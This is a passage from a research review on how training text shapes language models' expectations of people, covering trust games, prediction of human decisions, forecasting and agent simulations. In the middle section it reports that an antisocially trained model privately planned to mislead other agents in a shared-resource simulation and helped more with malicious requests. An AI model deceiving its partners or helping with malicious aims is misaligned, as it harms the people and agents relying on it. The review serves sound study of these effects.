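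The amounts the models sent were not consistent with the returns they predicted. The antisocial model sent a stranger $3.47, more than twice the original's $1.54, although it predicted a worse return. Kumar and colleagues also showed the models a record of the other player's ten previous exchanges. In some games, a random device rather than a person decided how much to return.

| Other player and record | Original | Prosocial | Antisocial |
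|---|---|---|---|
| Person who returned a good share | $6.2 | $8.6 | $7.3 |
| AI user who returned a good share | $6.0 | $8.6 | $3.7 |
| Person who returned little | $3.9 | $4.3 | $0.1 |
| Device that returned a good share | $5.1 | $8.9 | $9.0 |
| Device that returned little | $3.6 | $5.4 | $7.2 |

The antisocial model did not entrust its money to a person with a bad record but sent most of it to a device with the same record. Its distrust was therefore specific to people and not just a response to the risk of losing money.

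The prosocial model matters more for the argument about sanitizing, because a corpus without malice would presumably make a model more prosocial. It sent $4.3 to someone who had exploited ten earlier partners, which looks naive, but the original model sent almost as much, so prosocial training can't explain most of that amount. When the record showed only three exploitative exchanges, the prosocial model sent nothing.

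### Suspicion of ordinary requests

The clearest change was in how the models interpreted other people's intentions. Kumar and colleagues used 300 tasks from a published test, each worded in a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious way. The antisocial model attributed bad intent to 78% of the benign requests and 99% of the ambiguous ones. No other model exceeded 2% for benign requests or 23% for ambiguous ones.

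The antisocial model gave equally cynical interpretations of people who wanted advice. One user asked whether it would be wrong not to help her husband negotiate a discount on a car repair, since she had been doing so much for him already. According to the original model, she felt unappreciated and wanted balance, but according to the antisocial model, she was using the repair "as a tool for emotional leverage".

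Next, the researchers put five earlier requests from the same fictional user before each new one. Compared with a history of helpful requests, an exploitative history raised suspicion of ambiguous requests by 26 to 29 percentage points in the prosocial, self-advancing and task-focused models. The type of history made no difference in the antisocial model, because helpful requests did not lower its suspicion. The prosocial model was trained on 11 million words about well-meaning users but could still recognize a user who seemed ill-intentioned. This is evidence against the fear that a model with a rosy view of people will miss signs of malice in its context.

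Antisocial training changed the model's own character too. On a personality test, it chose the more Machiavellian answers 96% of the time, compared with 22% for the original model. It also gave more help with malicious requests, even though it was more suspicious of users.

In a fishing simulation, five models shared a lake and could keep fishing for 12 months only if they limited their catches. Groups of five original models always lasted the full 12 months. When an antisocial model replaced one of the originals, none of the 15 groups lasted, and in every run the antisocial model privately planned in its first month to mislead the others. When a prosocial model replaced one of the originals instead, 14 of 15 groups lasted.

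These changes make the suspicion harder to interpret. The model may have learned that people are exploitative, or it may have taken on the role of a schemer who assumes everyone else is scheming. Kumar and colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations by training on other texts. Sad stories about bad luck did not make the model suspicious of users, so a gloomy tone is not enough to cause the suspicion. Text about misbehaving AI did not cause it either, and only 7.8% of that model's answers endorsed the antisocial claim. However, that text barely affected how well the model behaved, so the comparison doesn't test what a badly behaved model would believe about people.

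### How little text was enough

In another test, Kumar and colleagues mixed antisocial documents into ordinary web text. When the documents made up 1% of the tokens, the model endorsed the antisocial claims 64.4% of the time, compared with 13.3% after training on web text alone. That 1% came from about 130 documents, which together were roughly as long as a novel, and the model was trained on each one about three times.

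One percent of a pretraining corpus might not have the same effect. The model was trained on these documents in a short final round, with little further training to dilute them, and they all contained the same claim. In a pretraining corpus of several trillion tokens, 1% would be tens of billions of tokens, surrounded by text that supports many different views of people.

### What did not replicate

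Kumar and colleagues repeated the work with another model, OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct. Its beliefs shifted in the same way, and on two kinds of multiple-choice question, all 240 answers endorsed the claims in the corpus it was trained on. The model also sent strangers more money after prosocial training ($3.4) than after antisocial training ($1.1).

The prosocial OLMo's expected return in the trust game was $12.6 and the antisocial one's was $13.2, a small difference in the wrong direction. This failure weakens the evidence more than the others do, because the expected return is the trust game measure closest to a prediction of what another person will do.

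Oddly, the antisocial Qwen had sent more money than the prosocial Qwen to the device when its record was bad. This also did not replicate with OLMo, where the prosocial model sent $6.5 and the antisocial model sent $3.5. In the fishing simulation, 6 of 15 all-prosocial Qwen groups lasted 12 months, compared with none of the 15 OLMo groups. The original OLMo was already worse at this task and lasted in only three of five runs. Adding a single antisocial OLMo still made every group collapse.

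### From stated motives to missing insults

*Social Priors* supports the premise that a model's expectations about people depend on what it reads, and the evidence is causal because the researchers chose the texts. But they added documents that state outright what most users want, rather than removing hostile language, and they added them to a model that had already finished its training. Sanitizing a corpus only changes the examples from which a model would have to infer how often people are hostile, which may have a weaker effect.

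The antisocial corpus also shows that a model trained on mostly polite text can still learn to expect malice. A toxicity filter would be unlikely to delete a policy brief about researchers who mislead their funders, but a rewriter that changed people's motives as well as their language would remove the malice.

The experiment can't show which model had the more accurate view, because no real people played the games or wrote the requests to reveal their intentions. It is also unknown what share of AI users mean to exploit someone. The antisocial model's 68 points are surely too many, but there is no measured figure to check the original model's 5 against.

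### Adding text and filtering it out

*Alignment Pretraining* compared adding text about AI during pretraining with removing it. It tested models with 6.9 billion parameters on questions that described a situation and offered an AI two actions, one of them tempting but harmful to the people the AI worked for.

The base model trained on unfiltered text chose the harmful action 45% of the time. The rate was 31% when the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI, and 9% when they instead left the corpus unfiltered and added stories and articles about well-behaved AI, which made up about 1% of the total. They based the added text on the same situations as the questions, but the pattern also held for questions with no matching text, where the rates were 40%, 22% and 6%.

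The advantage lasted through post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the post-trained model that had also been trained on the added text chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on unfiltered text alone.

If the same is true of text about people, a rewriter could change a model's expectations more by adding civil exchanges than by removing hostile ones. However, adding text was not always as effective. An equal amount of text about badly behaved AI raised the rate from 45% to 51% on the questions it matched and left it at 40% on the others.

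## Predicting decisions and forecasting outcomes

The experiments on filtering and rewriting rarely checked a model's predictions against what people did. Researchers who study human decisions and forecasting routinely do, because they have records of the offers people refused, the gambles they took and the wars that escalated. However, they usually test finished models and seldom know what the training corpus contained.

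### Choosing well and predicting people

A model can be good at making decisions but bad at predicting what other people will decide. For example, if the shopkeeper in the bicycle-lane thread asks an assistant how to answer her neighbor, the best advice may be to reply calmly, but the assistant may be wrong if it tells a moderator that the shopkeeper will do so.

Models' own choices differ from people's in fairly regular ways. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of research on strategic games, concludes that models usually play more fairly, more cooperatively or closer to the game-theoretic solution than people do. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that models generally made the choices that expected utility theory recommends. In economic and financial decisions, however, Bini and Jin (2026) found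 that more advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, but often gave rational ones in tasks about beliefs.

None of these results shows what the models expect of other people, because a model may predict accurately how people behave even if it would act differently itself.

To measure prediction, researchers can use the probabilities a model gives to its next token. Suppose a person must accept or reject an offer. The researchers give the model the rules and the history of the game, followed by an unfinished answer that stops just before the decision. The model might give a probability of 0.54 to "accept", 0.36 to "reject" and 0.10 to all other tokens combined. The researchers ignore the other tokens and rescale:

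P(accept) = 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36) = 0.6

The model doesn't have to write anything, so the method also works for base models, which may not follow an instruction to make a forecast.

### Repeated games

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) used this method on 120 pairs of models from 23 families. Each pair was a base model and a post-trained version from the same developer. The models predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in four groups of games.

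In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that loses value with each round. In the persuasion game, which lasts 20 rounds, a seller who profits from every sale describes a product, and the buyer decides whether to buy it. In the negotiation game, a buyer and a seller haggle over a price, and either can walk away and deal with someone else. In the fourth group, people played two games for ten rounds each. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In the Battle of the Sexes, two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which.

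Shapira and colleagues calculated the correlation between each model's predicted probabilities and people's decisions, and the model with the higher correlation won the comparison. They excluded a pair of models from a group of games if either model gave the decision words less than 80% of the total probability, or if both models' correlations were below 0.3. That left 235 comparisons for the repeated games. The last two rows of the table show tests without repeated play.

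| Test | Human data | Wins for base models | Wins for post-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 1,788 decisions | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 3,180 decisions | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 1,182 decisions | 25 | 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma and Battle of the Sexes | 3,900 decisions | 81 | 13 |
| Games played once | about 93,000 decisions | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 1,001 problems, 28 to 31 people each | 28 | 62 |

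In the repeated games, base models won 213 comparisons and post-trained models won 22. The advantage grew with model size. In bargaining, the median difference in correlation was 0.22 for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters and 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion.

In the persuasion game, base models had a larger advantage when buyers had reason to distrust the seller. They won 14.5 comparisons for every one they lost when the seller knew the product's quality, and could therefore lie about it, but only 2.3 when the seller didn't know. Shapira and colleagues suggest that base models better capture how people use information strategically.

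The ratio of nearly ten to one is not a reliable estimate of the odds for a new model, because many of the pairs are closely related. Qwen models alone account for 97 of the 235 comparisons. The people in these games were also playing against language models, which may provoke them less than an angry human would. In the first three games they saw only a name, such as Alice, and in the other two the researchers told them that the opponent might be a person or a machine.

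A correlation, like a recognition score, does not depend on the overall level of the predictions, which is a more serious limitation for the question of sanitizing. So although the base models were better at predicting when people were more likely to accept or cooperate, they could still have misjudged how often people did so.

### First rounds and single choices

In the first round, when there was no history to learn from, post-trained models beat base models 61 to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion. From the second round onward, base models won 82 to 4, 56 to 1 and 31 to 8, respectively.

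Shapira and colleagues found the same reversal in 2,416 two-player games that people played only once, with each player choosing between two options. Post-trained models won 57 of 71 comparisons overall and most of the comparisons for each of the 12 types of game. They also won 62 of 90 comparisons on lotteries, where a person might choose between a 60% chance of $10 (otherwise $2) and an 80% chance of $7 (otherwise $1).

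The reversal makes it unlikely that post-training simply damaged the models' abilities. A generally weaker model should have lost on lotteries too.

### A pull toward how people should act

Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training gives models a normative bias, meaning that they predict what people should do instead of what they do. Developers often have human raters compare a model's answers, and raters tend to approve of cooperative and fair ones. Training then makes such answers more likely. For a common form of this training, the ideal result is

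π*(*x*) = π₀(*x*) exp(*r*(*x*)/β) / *Z*

Here π₀(*x*) is the base model's probability for a response *x*, and *r*(*x*) is the reward for it. A larger β keeps the model closer to its original behavior, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a base model is equally likely to answer an insult with another insult or with a calm reply, and the calm reply earns 2β more reward. Training multiplies the odds of a calm reply by e², or about 7.4, so the probability of an insult falls from 50% to 12%. The trained model may retain what the base model learned about how people retaliate, but its replies would rarely show it.

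The formula describes the answers a model gives as an assistant. A rater who asks how an insulted shopkeeper will react might prefer the answer that she will swear, so it isn't obvious that the training should affect predictions about other people. Some of the post-trained models' errors could also come from giving their own choice instead of predicting someone else's.

Shapira and colleagues tested that possibility by rewording the prompts for bargaining and negotiation. When the prompt asked for a prediction of what a human would do, base models beat post-trained models 105 to 3. They won 92 to 5 when the prompt described the model as an outside observer, and 100 to 6 when it told the model to be selfish. Across ten wordings, base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons, so misunderstanding the task does not fully explain the post-trained models' losses.

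Most of the base models' advantage remained when both kinds of model received the same prompt layout. In the main comparison, base models received plain text, post-trained models received the chat layout they had learned to use, and base models won 9.7 comparisons for each one they lost. The ratio was 5 to 1 when both received plain text and 5.3 to 1 when both received the chat layout, which the base models had not trained on. Because these ratios are lower, the difference in layout may have contributed to the original result.

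The evidence for the normative explanation is weaker, partly because "how people should act" can mean two things. Raters may reward kindness, while in game theory players should do whatever serves their own interests. For the games played once, Shapira and colleagues compared predictions with the Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. Predictions from post-trained models had a correlation of 0.41 with the equilibrium and those from base models 0.28, while people's actual choices had a correlation of 0.62. But the equilibrium of a single Prisoner's Dilemma is for both players to betray each other, so a model that followed game theory would predict more betrayal there than a model that predicted everyone would be nice.

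Base models may also have done better because they are good at continuing patterns. If a buyer has refused the last four offers, predicting another refusal will often be right. This can help from the second round onward, but the first round has no earlier pattern to continue. That would explain the reversal even if no model's predictions were skewed toward how people should behave. Shapira and colleagues leave open whether base models gained most from modeling the opponent, from using the history or from the unfamiliarity of the sequences.

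To show that post-trained models expect too little retaliation, the researchers would need to compare average rates. For example, in every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma that followed a betrayal, they could compare how often people betrayed in return with how often each model expected them to.

### A wider set of psychology experiments

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of post-training on a much wider range of behavior. Their dataset, Psych-201, contains nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 people in hundreds of experiments. Each record is a transcript of one person's session, including the instructions and all their answers. In one experiment, people press a key to say whether "seaplane" or "bunkpunk" is an English word.

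Binz and colleagues scored each model's predictions of the human responses with the same logarithmic penalty that pretraining uses. Unlike a correlation, this penalty rises when a model gets the rates wrong. They expressed the effect of post-training as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by a measure of the spread of the values. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small.

Post-trained models predicted people less well than their base models did in almost every comparison. The average difference (*d*) was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step and 0.07 for models trained to handle images. The difference grew over successive generations of Qwen models.

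| Qwen generation | Average loss from instruction training (*d*) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

All of these effects are small by the usual convention, but their steady increase suggests that newer post-training methods interfere more. Meanwhile, the Qwen base models improved at predicting people from one generation to the next.

Post-training also tends to make a model more certain of its answers, which could raise the penalty even if its best guess about each person stayed the same. If greater certainty were the only change, the post-trained model's most likely answer should match people's responses at least as often as the base model's does. Binz and colleagues found that it matched them less often, so excess certainty can't be the whole explanation.

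The loss from post-training appeared in every area the team examined and was largest in experiments on reasoning and on language. This seems to conflict with Shapira and colleagues' finding that post-trained models were better on lotteries, but the two teams used different measures. A transcript of a whole session also lets a model pick up one person's habits, as do the later rounds of a repeated game, whereas Shapira and colleagues' lottery problems gave the models no earlier choices to learn from.

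### Assuming that people are rational

Some models clearly expect people to be more sensible than they are. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict people's choices between gambles in 9,831 problems, each answered by at least 15 people. In an invented example, a person can take $5 or a 60% chance of $10. The gamble is worth $6 on average, so someone maximizing expected value would take it, but many people would prefer the certain $5.

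When GPT-4o reasoned in writing before predicting people's choices, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with choosing the higher expected value, compared with only 0.48 for people's actual choices. Its predictions correlated with the actual choices at 0.61. When the researchers asked it to predict monkeys' choices instead, its predictions were less rational and closer to the human choices.

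The excess rationality mostly appeared when the models reasoned in writing. When GPT-4o answered immediately, the correlation with expected value was only 0.28. An analysis of GPT-4 Turbo's immediate answers suggested that it sometimes weighed the probabilities correctly and sometimes ignored them. A model's predictions of people's behavior can therefore depend on whether it reasons in writing first, even though its training corpus is the same.

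Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse task, inferring what someone likes from what they choose. In an earlier experiment, people had ranked 47 choices by how strongly each one suggested that the chooser liked a particular item. People's rankings closely matched those of a rational model, and GPT-4o's correlated with people's at up to 0.97. People apparently assume that others choose more rationally than they actually do, and language models may have absorbed this assumption from human writing. If so, a model could learn a common misconception even from an uncensored corpus.

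The same error can lose a game. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) studies the beauty contest, in which players pick numbers and the winner is whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average. If the fraction is two thirds and the average guess is 36, the best answer is 24. A player who assumes that everyone will reason endlessly about everyone else's reasoning picks 0 and loses. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that models including ChatGPT and Claude often lost by playing "too smart", whether their opponents were first-year students or experienced scientists.

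Expecting people to be rational is different from expecting them to be kind. A rational insurance fraudster hides the fraud well, and a rational neighbor may have nothing to gain from an insult. The results support the idea that models idealize people, but the fact that a model overestimates how well people do arithmetic is poor evidence that it underestimates their cruelty.

Liu and colleagues suggest a cause in the training data. Writers and editors correct mistakes and bad logic in articles, blog posts and books before publishing them, so a model is trained on a tidier version of human thought than the real one. This editing sanitizes the text without any deliberate filtering, and keeping every hostile page in the corpus would not undo it. They also suggest that preference training may teach a model what raters expect of people. They did not test either explanation by changing how a model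 was trained.

### The corpus that both models share

Shapira and colleagues, like Binz and colleagues, compare pairs of base and post-trained models in which both models share a pretraining corpus. The differences within each pair therefore arise after pretraining, and the comparison can't reveal any damage from filtering that both models share.

Suppose people retaliate in 50% of cases, a base model predicts 40% and its post-trained version predicts 15%. Post-training accounts for the 25-point difference between the models. The base model's 10-point underestimate could come from a toxicity filter, the unfiltered web's biases or the model's limited abilities. The difference between the models would still be 25 points if the filter had no effect, or if it had lowered both predictions by another 10 points.

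Base models usually predicted people better than the assistants built from them, and many of the base models that did so were probably trained on filtered text. Qwen models account for the most comparisons, and the technical reports for Qwen, Gemma and OLMo mention toxicity classifiers. If an assistant seems naive about people, post-training is therefore a more likely cause than filtering, at least when the task resembles these games.

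The effects of filtering and post-training may also interact rather than simply add up. In the 4chan experiments, preference training made a model trained on some 4chan text much less toxic but barely changed the model trained on none. Filtering could similarly change how much post-training alters a model's predictions about people.

Qwen base models have steadily become better at predicting people, so their developers' current filtering has not been harmful enough to prevent improvement. But newer models also learn from more text and use more computing power, so they might have improved even more with an unfiltered corpus. Researchers could test this by applying Shapira and colleagues' method to two base models that differ only in filtering.

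### Results of social science experiments

Predicting a group's average response is a different task from predicting what one person will do. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) covers 70 survey experiments with 119,330 participants in the United States. The experiments produced 469 effects, each a difference between groups who saw different material. The researchers had GPT-4 simulate answers from representative Americans, then compared the simulated groups.

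The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human judges. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the research by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, gave a correlation of 0.85 for 476 effects. The correlation remained high for studies that appeared after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model had not merely memorized published results.

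GPT-4 consistently overestimated the size of the effects. If reading an article changed people's views by two points on a scale, the model might predict a change of four. Even so, it often predicted correctly which article would have more influence. On a second collection of 15 very large studies with 606 effects, its predictions correlated less strongly with the results, though the correlations were still comparable to those of pooled experts.

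Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, tested forecasts of an experiment on emotions, gender and how people perceive others, a subject closer to hostility. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for those of the older GPT-3.5. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 are both finished models from the same company, and the study doesn't show whether their corpora or some other difference caused the improvement.

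Field experiments record what people do, such as whether they vote or pay a bill on time, while survey experiments mostly record what they say. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) tried to predict the results of field experiments. *Simulating Public Opinion* summarizes research of this kind in which GPT-4 chose the right outcome for about 78% of 319 published field experiments, but did worse on those about gender or set outside the West.

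The uneven results could reflect gaps in the training text, since filters disproportionately remove writing by and about some groups. They could equally reflect how little people have written about those places, or how hard the experiments are to predict. High average accuracy also doesn't rule out poor predictions of hostile behavior, because few experimenters try to make participants hostile to each other.

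### Scoring forecasts of events

Forecasting competitions ask for probabilities of public events, such as whether a ceasefire will hold. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a riot an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes that someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and that the rule rewards forecasters for stating the probability they believe.

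A good score can be misleading when the event is rare. Suppose 5% of protests turn violent. A forecaster who gives every protest a 5% chance of violence scores 0.0475. One who always says 1%, a fifth of the true rate, scores 0.0491. For this reason, *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compared models' scores on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket with the score of a forecast based only on how often events of each kind occur.

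By the standard measures, the best AI forecasters are now about as good as the best people. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, September 2026) reported that an AI had won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, professionals had led by 20.03 points.

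The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares models with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) describes the same narrowing gap. The forecasting company Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a single round in 2024, while the models kept improving. That objection doesn't apply to the Metaculus comparison, where people and bots forecast in the same season.

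Epoch AI explains that ForecastBench generates some of its questions from databases, including ACLED, which records political violence and protests around the world. But an overall score combines the ACLED questions with others about share prices and economic statistics, so it could hide a consistent error about violence. In the protest example, underestimating violence by a factor of five carried a penalty of only 0.0016 points. The institute's earlier update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the whole gap between the best models and superforecasters at 0.017.

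Success at forecasting still counts against the strongest version of the argument that sanitized corpora distort a model's picture of people. If that picture were badly false, models should struggle with questions about elections, strikes and wars. But *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that every model it tested scored better on politics and governance than on economics and finance.

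However, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) explains that the best forecasters are usually specialized systems with extra software around the model. That software can compensate for gaps in the training corpus. A precise filter also keeps news reports and histories, which cover wars and elections much more than quarrels between neighbors.

Alexander's first open question is whether AI can make conditional forecasts, such as how the chance of a stock market crash would change if the Democrats won an election. Similar conditional rates matter when assessing the effects of sanitized training data, because a model might predict well that a town council will approve a bicycle lane and still misjudge how residents would react if the mayor insulted them.

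### Forecasting armed conflict

Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, tested how well Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o forecast violence and tried to relate their errors to their training data. In each of 660 cases across 22 countries, the models received only a country and a period, and had to predict whether deaths from armed conflict over 30 days would rise above 130% of their recent level.

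Myanmar had 0.29 English-language news articles per violent event, while Israel had 63.9, about 220 times as many. Nemkova used these ratios as a rough guide to how much text about each conflict was in the models' training data.

For the seven countries with the least coverage, Llama predicted an escalation in all 210 cases, although only 53 escalated. For the four with the most coverage (Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland), GPT-4o predicted no escalations, although five occurred. Nemkova concludes that the models sort countries into categories instead of forecasting.

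GPT-4o's answers for the four heavily covered countries look more reasonable given how rare escalation was there. It occurred in only 4% of cases, so a forecaster who knew only that rate would also answer "no" every time. Yes-or-no answers can't distinguish that forecaster from one who thinks escalation is impossible.

Across all the countries, neither model underpredicted violence. Nemkova's published accuracy figures imply that Llama predicted an escalation in about 456 of the 660 cases and GPT-4o in about 273, while the true number was 132. This test showed no sign that sanitized text had biased these models toward predicting peace.

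Nemkova then added the number of violent events in each of the previous three months to the prompt. GPT-4o's total fell to about 154 predicted escalations, much closer to the true number, but only about 24 of them were correct. Picking 154 cases at random would have found about 31 escalations. GPT-4o predicted nearly the right overall rate of escalation, which could hide its failure to predict when escalation would happen.

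A simple statistical formula did better than either model, with an F1 score of 0.402. It used eleven measurements of recent violence and no information about the country. Llama scored 0.374 without the event counts and 0.252 with them, and GPT-4o scored 0.333 and 0.168. The formula had an advantage, because its data included recent deaths while the models saw at most three event counts. Both models are also much older than the systems that now match superforecasters.

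Nemkova attributes the errors to uneven news coverage in the models' training text but acknowledges that the evidence is only correlational, since neither model's training data was available. If that explanation is right, Llama's answers resemble the old problem of reporting bias. Much of the English-language news about a country like South Sudan may concern war, and a model trained on little else about the country could predict war there every month. More reports from quiet months might correct that, but more violent text would not.

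Neither uneven news coverage nor the editing that Liu and colleagues suspect involves a toxicity filter. Neither study tested its explanation by training models on different corpora or found that models underpredict aggression.

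## Simulating conversations and groups

A forecaster asks a model for one number, such as the chance that a council will approve a bicycle lane. In a simulation, the model plays the residents, and researchers watch what the group does. Social scientists use simulations to try out changes they can't easily test on real people, such as a new moderation rule for a forum. Each message the model writes becomes part of the prompt for the next, so a small error about how people respond can grow over a conversation.

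### How researchers build a simulation

An agent is a language model instructed to act as one member of a group. Researchers usually give it a persona, which is a description of the person to play, and the earlier messages. They also need a turn-taking rule to decide who speaks next. To simulate the bicycle-lane thread, they could tell one agent to play a shopkeeper who has lost customers, show it the neighbor's insult and ask it to reply. A second agent would then answer as the neighbor.

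The amount of detail that simulated agents receive about a person varies a lot. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues, 2025) modeled agents on 1,186 X users who had discussed the 2024 US presidential election. One version of each agent received only a score for the user's political leaning, and the other received the user's name, bio and 30 past posts. Each version wrote a short reply to a real thread, and the researchers compared that reply with what the user had written there.

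Bian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, put agents in a chatroom, gave each a social role such as schoolteacher, and had them take turns speaking in a fixed order. Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, simulated a whole technology forum on Voat, a site similar to Reddit. Each agent had an age, an education, political views, interests and a set level of toxicity. On each turn, an agent could do nothing or choose one of two randomly offered actions, such as commenting or sharing a link. Agents had no memory of their own and saw at most three earlier messages in a thread.

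If the simulated residents are too polite, the cause could be the pretraining corpus, post-training, the persona or the rest of the prompt.

### What counts as a match

A simulation can match people on average but not in how much they differ from each other, or in how they change over time.

On the hypothetical forum described earlier, half of the messages that follow an insult are hostile, compared with about 2% of all messages. Suppose simulated users retaliate only 10% of the time but otherwise behave the same. A moderator who used the simulation to plan for long quarrels would see almost none, even though the overall rate of hostile messages would fall only to 1.1%, an error that might look tolerable. An insult would lead to three more hostile messages in a row 0.1% of the time (0.1³), compared with 12.5% (0.5³) on the forum itself, so such runs would be 125 times too rare.

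To compare a model's average with the human average, Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, sets a margin in advance, such as 10 percentage points. The model counts as matching people only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference falls inside that margin. A noisy result therefore can't pass just because it isn't clearly different from the human one.

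*An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) examines a social network whose members are all AI agents. Most of the network's toxic posts came from many moderately toxic accounts, as on Twitter. However, toxic and non-toxic agents were less separated from each other than toxic and non-toxic people are.

### Chatrooms without arguments

Bian and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. Every model's simulated conversations were more positive in tone than human ones, except that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 matched one of the two human datasets. The agents used fewer words of disagreement and negation than people did. They also repeated each other more and stayed on whatever topic came up first. Once an agent had mentioned a park, the others kept talking about picnics and relaxing there. The researchers also tried groups of up to 32 agents with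 one small Llama model, and the tone grew more positive as groups grew beyond five.

The people in the comparison were themselves polite. They were paid crowdworkers. In one dataset, pairs of strangers got to know each other while playing characters from short profiles, and in the other, they discussed newspaper articles and facts from Wikipedia. Neither task gave them much reason to quarrel. The models were more positive than even these people, which is good evidence of a bias, but it doesn't show how much hostility the models would leave out of a real dispute.

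Bian and colleagues blame much of the bias on preference training. In two preference-training datasets, the answers that raters preferred were more positive than the ones they rejected, and closer in meaning to the prompt. But they describe this evidence as correlational and did not test any base models, so a sanitized corpus could have produced the same cheerfulness. The setup could have contributed too, because agents that speak in a fixed cycle can't interrupt, ignore someone or walk out.

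*From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, points out that simulated discussions among post-trained models often drift toward consensus, even though the models' pretraining text included social media. Post-training is therefore a plausible cause, but filtering could also have removed many of the quarrels from the social media text before pretraining.

### Too many professionals

Bian and colleagues also found a bias unrelated to hostility. They had the models invent social roles for the agents, sorted the roles by occupation, and compared them with worldwide employment. Then they counted how often examples of each occupation appear in Google's collection of digitized books.

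| Occupation | Share of the world's workers | Share of roles the models invented | Share of occupation mentions in books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 10.4% | 26.6% to 62.2% | 52.2% |
| Managers | 3.5% | up to 13.5% | 13.6% |
| Agricultural, forestry, fishery and elementary workers | 40.2% | 0.7% to 6.4% | 1.7% |

The models' imaginary societies have far too many professionals and hardly any farm laborers, and so do books. The skew in books exists because writers cover some jobs more than others, just as they mention murder more than exhaling, and not because of toxicity filters. A model could therefore learn an idealized picture of society from an unsanitized corpus.

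The resemblance doesn't prove that books caused the models' bias, because the researchers couldn't inspect the training corpora and used Google's collection as a stand-in. The share of professionals also ranged from 26.6% for DeepSeek's reasoning model to 62.2% for Llama 4, so a skew common to all written text can't be the whole explanation. Even so, a simulated population full of contented professionals is poor evidence that someone filtered the corpus.

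### Telling simulated replies from real ones

Other researchers have compared models with people on real social media, where people are less polite. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine open models reply to posts from X, Bluesky and Reddit's main politics forum, then trained a classifier to tell the models' replies from human ones. When the models had only a persona description, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time. After the team improved the prompts and picked the most human-looking of 20 replies, the classifier was still right 70% to 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

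To find out how the models' replies differed from human ones, the team trained a second classifier on measurable features such as word length, emoji, sentiment and toxicity. Toxicity was among the most useful features for nearly every model on all three sites. On X and Reddit it became more important after the prompts improved, while features such as the number of hashtags became less important. This ranking shows that human and machine replies differed in toxicity, but not which were more toxic.

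Human readers are easier to fool. In *The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025), 203 participants saw real Reddit discussions beside simulated ones and picked the real one only 61% of the time. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B generated the simulated discussions without personas. About half of the most accurate participants mentioned tone as a clue, such as a lack of sarcasm or humor, and about a fifth said the simulated users agreed too much or had no personality. A simulation can thus seem plausible to most readers and still get the emotional side of a discussion wrong.

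Post-training probably explains part of the difference that Pagan and colleagues measured. Their classifier was worse at telling base models from people than post-trained models from people; the base models came from the Llama, Mistral and Apertus families. The team tested both a base and a post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B, which share a corpus. Apertus's developers lightly filtered its corpus for toxicity, but it was still among the hardest models to tell from people, so this filtering does not seem to have made its writing obviously artificial.

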